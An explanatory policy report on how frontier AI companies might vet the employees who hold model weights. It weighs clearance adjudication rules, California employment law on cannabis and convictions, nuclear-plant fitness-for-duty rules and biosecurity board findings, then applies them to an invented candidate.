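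Under the letter, access depended on citizenship and immigration status rather than on anything a person had done. Export law doesn't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a researcher from Beijing with a green card could have kept his access while a colleague from London on a work visa lost hers. The rule had the advantage of requiring no prediction about character, but it removed people on a scale that few vetting schemes would. Just Security cites figures showing that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, though many of them are probably citizens or permanent residents by now.

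The department backed down only on those two models and could send a similar letter about the next one. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether but dropped the idea after companies objected. The article recommends judging such employees by their contacts and conduct, and adapting SEAD 4 for the most sensitive posts.

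### What the White House Accord covers

In late September 2026, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact with the President, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself* reports that the 308-word agreement calls for companies to follow safety protocols and set up internal monitoring teams.

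Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do in early December. By the end of the year, each company will form a team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and will announce a process for checking that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Nothing on the list concerns screening employees or limiting which of them can reach the weights. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for internal controls in place, and those standards could still cover staff.

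## Which clearance inferences carry over to AI company staff

AI companies have to decide for themselves which facts about a person matter until the government sets up a vetting scheme for them. In July 2026 Just Security proposed that companies borrow from two existing systems. One is the technology control plan, a written procedure that defence contractors and chip makers use to decide who may work with export-controlled technology. The other is SEAD 4, which companies would adapt only for the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. Those people would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting.

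Stricter checks for the people with the most access fit the threshold formula given earlier. But the article's examples of factors to weigh are foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. It doesn't discuss how a company should judge drug use, broken rules or promises to reform.

### Cannabis where the state allows it

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where adults can buy cannabis legally. An engineer who smokes on Saturday isn't impaired on Monday, and an employer worried about impairment can check for it at work. Cannabis use also gives a blackmailer little leverage, since few Californians would hand over a model to hide something their friends do openly. A researcher on a visa is more vulnerable to blackmail, because immigration officers can refuse entry to a noncitizen who admits a cannabis offence.

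The remaining inference, that someone who breaks the federal cannabis ban will break other rules, is weak wherever careful people also ignore the ban. Clearance holders have at least accepted a rule against drug use, but most California employers can't prohibit cannabis use outside work, so their staff don't break a comparable rule by using it then.

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act has protected cannabis users since January 2024. The California Civil Rights Department's *Discrimination in Employment* (2024) explains that an employer with five or more staff generally can't ask applicants about past cannabis use, or penalise anyone for using it off duty and away from the workplace. The employer may still ban cannabis at work and test for other drugs. It can reject an applicant over a test that finds psychoactive THC, but generally not over one that finds only the inactive traces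 left after the effect wears off. A worker has three years to complain, and the remedies include getting the job and damages for emotional distress.

A company that copied the government's marijuana questions onto its own form would therefore probably break the law. Waiting for applicants to volunteer the information wouldn't avoid the problem, because the law also restricts how the company uses it.

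There is an exception for posts that require "a federal government background investigation or security clearance". The full text on Counsel Stack, a legal research service, ties the exception to Defense Department regulations for contractors, or to equivalent regulations at other agencies. A private company's own vetting doesn't qualify, however strict it is. A voluntary partnership with the government might not qualify either, unless such regulations required the investigation for the post.

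Thiergart and colleagues mention classified contracts as one way to involve the government. If custodians of the weights then needed clearances, their employers could ask about cannabis again, and the federal ban on clearing current users would apply. Custodians would also normally have to be US citizens. A company that took this route to get the government's intelligence on foreign agents would also have to accept its marijuana rules, and many of its staff would be ineligible to be custodians.

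### Other drugs and past addiction

California's protection for off-duty use covers only cannabis, so a company can still count recent cocaine use against someone. The company has to be more careful about past addiction, because the federal Americans with Disabilities Act protects many people who have recovered from addiction, though not people who currently use illegal drugs. The Act generally doesn't treat past casual use as a disability, so someone who has recovered from heroin addiction may have a stronger legal claim than someone who once took mushrooms.

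A private employer that rejects someone just for an old diagnosis risks a discrimination claim. It would do better to ask whether the person can do the job safely now.

Private employers can deal with relapse without relying on promises, as nuclear power plants do. Most plant operators are private companies, but they must follow federal rules on who may enter sensitive areas without an escort. Under *Sanctions*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), a worker loses access for at least 14 days after a first confirmed positive test and for at least five years after a second. Any drug or alcohol violation after that brings a permanent ban. Anyone who tries to cheat a test is permanently banned the first time.

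A worker who tests positive for the first time can return only if a substance abuse expert finds him fit for duty and draws up a treatment and testing plan. He must then take unannounced tests at least once a quarter for three years and pass at least 15, according to eCFR's *Authorization with potentially disqualifying fitness-for-duty information*.

Passing 15 random tests is much better evidence than a signature, though how much better depends on how often the person uses the drug. Suppose again that each use is detectable for three days. A weekly user has a four in seven chance of passing one test and about a 1 in 4,400 chance of passing all 15. A monthly user has a 90 percent chance of passing each test and about a 21 percent chance of passing them all.

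With fixed penalties, workers also know what to expect, which they don't under SEAD 4. But the lengths of the penalties are rather arbitrary. In March 2026 the government added eCFR's *Fitness-for-Duty Programs for Facilities Licensed Under 10 CFR Part 53* (2026), a separate set of rules for reactors licensed under a new system. Under those rules, a second positive test bars a worker for at least three years instead of five, according to CustomsMobile's reprint.

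Some decisions also still depend on individual judgement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About Sanctions* includes a question from a contractor who failed a test in 2010, lost access for three years and completed four hours of counselling. In 2015 another plant refused him because it considered that programme inadequate. The commission's staff replied that the rules don't specify a treatment and that each site's expert decides what a person needs.

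An AI company has less reason to run such a programme. A reactor operator who is high can cause an accident within minutes, but a custodian of model weights should have a second person checking his work for mistakes.

### Copied files and bypassed controls

Rule violations are a better guide to how someone will treat model weights, but they vary a lot in what they reveal.

Taking a former employer's files is the past conduct closest to stealing model weights. In both cases, someone with legitimate access deliberately copies valuable company data and takes it out of the company's control. But people take files for different reasons. Keeping a few of one's own design notes as a souvenir is weaker evidence that someone would steal weights than downloading a whole code repository the week before joining a competitor. The AI company should find out what the person took, whether they used or shared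 it, and whether they hid what they were doing.

Bypassing access controls is harder to judge. Researchers under deadline pressure share passwords or give themselves permissions they should have requested, usually to get their work done. Guideline M can excuse a minor shortcut, and most people who take one aren't thieves. But a habit of bypassing controls matters more in someone who administers the machines that store model weights. Repeated bypasses after a warning are worse than a single bypass that the person reported voluntarily.

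Careless handling, such as leaving a laptop unlocked or pasting confidential code into a public chatbot, is weak evidence of whether someone would steal. It matters because an outsider could exploit it to get in. Retraining and better software are sensible responses, and a company can check whether they worked.

Whistleblowing can look like theft in a computer log because the employee may copy confidential documents and send them outside the company. But the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing safety risks who report serious dangers to the authorities. A vetting officer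 who treated a protected report as a security violation could break the law.

It would also be a poor inference that someone who gives a regulator ten relevant pages would sell the weights. That person has put a legal or moral duty above loyalty to the company. Edward Snowden also thought he was serving the public, so an adjudicator may fairly worry about someone who copies far more than the complaint needs, or who decides alone what to publish. A company can reasonably consider how much someone disclosed and to whom, but it shouldn't count the complaint itself against anyone.

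### What California allows about convictions

A company that finds a conviction must follow the state's Fair Chance Act, which normally bars employers from asking about criminal history before making a conditional job offer. Before withdrawing an offer because of a conviction, the employer must decide whether the conviction has a "direct and adverse relationship" with the specific duties of the job. The final regulation requires "a reasoned, evidence-based determination", according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. The law firm Epstein Becker Green lists the three factors the employer must consider: the nature and gravity of the offence, the time since the offence or the end of the sentence, and the nature of the job.

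Adjudicators also consider the first two factors. The third makes the Act resemble the individual nexus test, under which officials must explain how this person's conduct could cause harm in this post. The California Civil Rights Council's *Additional Modifications to Text of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2023), a late draft of the regulation, suggested asking whether the circumstances of the offence, or the kind of harm it caused, are likely to arise at work. A conviction for stealing trade secrets would plainly count against a weight custodian. One for a bar fight probably wouldn't, though an adjudicator could say it shows a disregard for rules.

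The draft also barred employers from using some records at all, including most arrests that didn't lead to a conviction, juvenile cases, expunged convictions, and minor marijuana possession convictions at least two years old. DOHA's appeal board reversed a clearance over an expunged record of teenage sexual assaults. A California employer bound by the draft's limits couldn't have used that record, even for its most sensitive post.

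Before an employer finally withdraws an offer, the candidate gets written notice, a copy of any report the employer used and, under the draft, at least five business days to reply. The candidate can dispute the record or send evidence of rehabilitation, such as steady work, counselling or letters from supervisors. The employer must show how the record relates to the job, whereas a DOHA judge presumes the connection.

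The Act also affects companies that start vetting people they already employ. Morgan Lewis' *California Approves Amended Regulations on Employers' Consideration of Criminal History* (2023) reports that many current employees gained the Act's protections in October 2023. Littler, another law firm, says these include staff whose criminal history an employer reviews because of a change in policy or practice. A company that introduced custodian vetting would probably have to make an individual assessment before removing a long-serving engineer over an old conviction.

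The Act governs criminal history, so it doesn't restrict how a company judges someone who copied files but never faced charges. California law therefore blocks much of the weakest inference, from cannabis, but largely permits the stronger one from copied files.

### What a signature adds

Instead of a statement of intent about drugs, a company can ask everyone with access to its secrets to sign an agreement not to copy, disclose or misuse them. The agreement covers the harm the company fears, and a court can enforce it. But since nobody gets access without signing, the company can't use the signature to tell honest employees from dishonest ones.

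Thiergart and colleagues would also restrict what custodians do after they leave. California courts generally won't enforce a ban on joining a competitor, so those restrictions would mostly have to cover what former custodians disclose and take with them.

Requiring staff to report foreign travel and contacts is more useful than either kind of promise, because it keeps giving the company facts it can check. If an engineer reports a week in Lisbon but his laptop connects from Riyadh during that week, the company can ask him why.

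Failing to report a contact is weaker evidence of spying than it seems, however. Suppose 400 honest employees have regular contacts that the rules cover, and 10 percent of them forget to report one, while a single spy deliberately hides his. Only 1 of the 41 people with an unreported contact is a spy. The company should first ask each of them about the contact, and dismiss only those who lie or keep failing to report.

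### Nationality, contacts and conduct

The June 2026 export letter to Anthropic restricted access by citizenship and immigration status. In November Mint reported a similar concern from Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, who described foreign nationals at AI companies as a security threat. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, would be one of her group's best examples, but the letter's rule would have let him keep his access because, according to Mint, he was a lawful permanent resident of the United States.

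Just Security favors a test of "substantive contacts", taken from the rules on exporting military technology. Under those rules, nationality alone doesn't prohibit access in certain transfers. The rules direct companies to look for regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion.

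This test is closer to the behaviour a company should worry about. A company using it could clear a Chinese-born researcher with no such ties and raise questions about an American who consults for a foreign state's investment fund. If prosecutors are right about Alfozan's messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, the test would have covered those too, provided he disclosed them or the company found them.

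The contacts test is weakest when the contacts are ordinary citizens. A researcher who phones her mother in Shanghai every Sunday has continuing contact with a Chinese national, and so do most people who grew up in China. If the company counts that against her, the test in effect screens people by nationality. The company should give more weight to contacts who work for a government, offer money or jobs, or ask about her work. It should also ask everyone in the same role the same questions, because employers can't discriminate by national origin.

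Export law will still exclude some people, whatever their contacts. Companies may need a licence before a Chinese researcher can see certain technology, and government policy is to refuse licences for military technical data. Just Security would bar such employees from tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, but not from working with models in general.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) also makes it difficult to check contacts. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report. But Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies can't share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate.

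A recruited agent could learn from a background report what investigators had missed, but an innocent candidate needs the same report to show that they confused her with someone else. The government itself explains clearance denials in writing, as far as national security permits. Just Security suggests that Congress override ICRAA's procedures for a narrow set of AI posts. A sensible override would let companies withhold sources and methods but require them to tell the candidate roughly what the concern is.

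### How nuclear plants vet their staff

A superseded rule for nuclear plants, kept by the online law library Chan Robles, made the adjudicators' central inference explicit by calling for an investigation into "past actions which are indicative of an individual's future reliability". The current rule, eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, requires "high assurance" that people with unescorted access are trustworthy and reliable. It also covers anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security through its computers, even from outside the plant.

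The operator reviews the person's full credit history and entire criminal record, checks references who aren't close relatives, and arranges a psychological assessment. It looks at only the last three years of employment. Lying about any required personal history is enough reason to refuse access.

Much of the rule concerns people already in the job. Everyone it covers takes yearly training in spotting worrying behaviour and must report it. They must also report their own arrests promptly, and the operator must reconsider their access the same day it receives the report. Supervisors review each person every year. Network administrators and some other key staff have new criminal and credit checks every three years, and others every five. A manager must approve the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days.

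An AI company could easily copy the 31-day list. Most engineers who once needed to handle the weights will move to other projects, and the company can remove their access without judging their character.

The appeal procedure is also worth copying. An operator that refuses someone access must tell them why, let them add information and offer an impartial, independent review by its own management. If they ask in writing, it must promptly give them the information behind the refusal, but it can withhold the names of sources. The person has no access during the review, so the procedure doesn't increase the risk to the plant.

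Sharing information about refusals would be more troubling among AI companies than among nuclear operators. Nuclear operators share this information, and a person refused by one plant can't enter another until he has gone through the whole initial process there. If the few frontier AI companies did the same, one mistaken judgement could shut a researcher out of most of the field.

### The biosecurity board's doubts

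In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, took a more sceptical view of vetting. The government had asked it how to make sure that researchers with access to dangerous pathogens were reliable, after the FBI blamed a scientist at a federal laboratory for the 2001 anthrax letters, which infected 22 people and killed five.

Researchers with access to select agents (dangerous pathogens and toxins) already had to pass a federal check for felony convictions, terrorist links, unlawful drug use and a few other grounds for exclusion. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) considered adding measures used in nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, such as clearances, polygraphs and psychological tests. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) found little evidence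 that any of these measures could identify an insider who would do harm. The board noted that psychological tests can detect serious mental illness but rarely detect malicious intent. It called credit checks "essentially meaningless" for assessing vulnerability, because the staff ranged from students to senior professors with very different finances.

That last judgement goes too far, given the evidence that debt is somewhat more common among spies. The board's reasoning also applies less well to AI companies. Where most technical staff are highly paid, serious debt is rarer and so may be more informative.

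The board recommended against a national reliability programme, partly because it feared that talented researchers would leave the field or the country. AI companies have the same fear. The board also argued that guarding laboratories can remove only part of the risk, because most dangerous pathogens also exist in nature and a terrorist could get them there. This argument doesn't carry over to AI companies. A company's unreleased weights exist only where the company has put them, so guarding them and vetting the people who can copy them removes more of the risk.

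The board favoured attentive leaders, close-knit teams and colleagues who report problems, rather than new tests. It also considered past work a useful guide to future conduct, and advised employers to speak to previous employers in person instead of relying on letters. This advice suits an AI company because a former manager may know about copied files that don't appear in any public record. The board had no better data for these recommendations than for the tests it rejected, but the recommendations cost less and do less harm if they don't work.

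The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) examined the same laboratories that year. It pointed out that people in several major espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening, and it considered how to monitor staff on the job. The board later looked at video monitoring and the two-person rule. It didn't recommend either for broad use and said institutions should consider them only after assessing their risks and effects, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*. The case for a two-person rule is stronger at an AI company, where few people need to move the weights, and only infrequently.

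### No judge and no published decisions

An AI company employee who loses access to the model weights has no equivalent of DOHA's judges and appeal board. He can complain to a state agency or sue if he thinks the company broke employment law, but not merely because he thinks it misjudged him.

The lack of published decisions also affects people who never appeal. Critics could compare Foreman's and Borgstrom's rulings on marijuana only because DOHA publishes both. If two AI companies treated the same history differently, or one company treated two similar engineers differently, outsiders would probably never know.

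A company could fix part of this on its own by adopting the nuclear industry's review procedure, adding an outside reviewer, and publishing short anonymous summaries of its decisions. A company would have only a few dozen custodians, and colleagues might recognise them in the summaries, so it would be better for several companies to publish theirs together.

### One candidate under three approaches

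An invented candidate shows how much depends on which approach a company takes. She is a software engineer in San Francisco applying to be a weight custodian at an AI company. She used cannabis most weekends until 14 months ago. Four years ago, on her last day at a chip design firm, she copied 300 internal files to her own drive. Nine months later, before anyone had asked, she told the firm and returned the drive. The firm found no sign that she had shared or used the files and took no action. She volunteers all of this to the AI company and signs a promise to stay off cannabis and obey the access rules.

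An adjudicator applying SEAD 4 would treat the cannabis as a concern that she can probably answer. Her 14 months fall between the 13 that failed in one DOHA case and the 15 that succeeded in another, but she had no clearance at the time and has broken no earlier promise about drugs. The files are a bigger problem. Guideline K covers them, she copied them deliberately, and her delay was nine months, whereas Hogan thought four months was too long to correct a form. The adjudicator must resolve doubts against her and would probably refuse clearance.

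A critic who requires a nexus would ignore the cannabis, because nothing connects it to the weights. He may be as strict as the adjudicator about the files, since copying an employer's data is almost exactly what the company fears a custodian will do. He would want to know why she copied them. He might accept her if most of the files were her own work and she never opened them again, but he would refuse her if they covered a project she was about to compete with, however long ago it was.

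Supporters of monitoring staff on the job would ask what an employee could do alone. They might let her approve other people's transfers for six months before she could start one herself, with a log she can't edit. But a stolen copy can't be recalled, so the company can't learn from a failure and try again.

| | Adjudicator | Nexus critic | Supporter of watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis | A concern, probably answered | Irrelevant | Irrelevant unless it affects her work |
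| Copied files | Serious, and disclosed late | Serious, depending on her motive | A reason to limit what she can do alone |
| Signed promise | Some weight on drugs, little on files | Little weight | Useful if someone checks that she keeps it |
| Custodian post | Probably refuse | Refuse unless the motive was harmless | Admit in stages |

None of them should give much weight to her promise to obey the access rules. She had almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement at the chip firm and broke it. Returning the drive unprompted is better evidence, because it exposed her to a lawsuit she could have avoided by keeping quiet.

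Under California law, the company can't hold her past cannabis use against her unless the job falls under the federal exception. That leaves the adjudicator and the nexus critic disagreeing mainly about why she copied the files, which the company can investigate by speaking to her old manager.

Their disagreement with the supporter of watching depends on how well the controls work. Suppose the candidate has a 1 in 200 chance of trying to steal the weights, and a theft would do so much harm that the company should accept a risk of no more than 1 in 2,000. The controls must then stop at least 90 percent of attempts. If they stop 95 percent, the risk that she steals the weights falls to 1 in 4,000 and the company can accept her. If they stop only 80 percent, it falls to 1 in 1,000 and the company should refuse. The company could roughly estimate the share its controls stop by paying trusted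 staff to try to smuggle out a dummy file.

The company also has less to lose by refusing her than an agency does by denying someone a clearance. It needs only a few custodians and can probably find another candidate. It could still offer her an ordinary engineering post, where a theft would do far less damage, so the acceptable risk might be 1 in 100. She would meet that threshold even without the extra controls.
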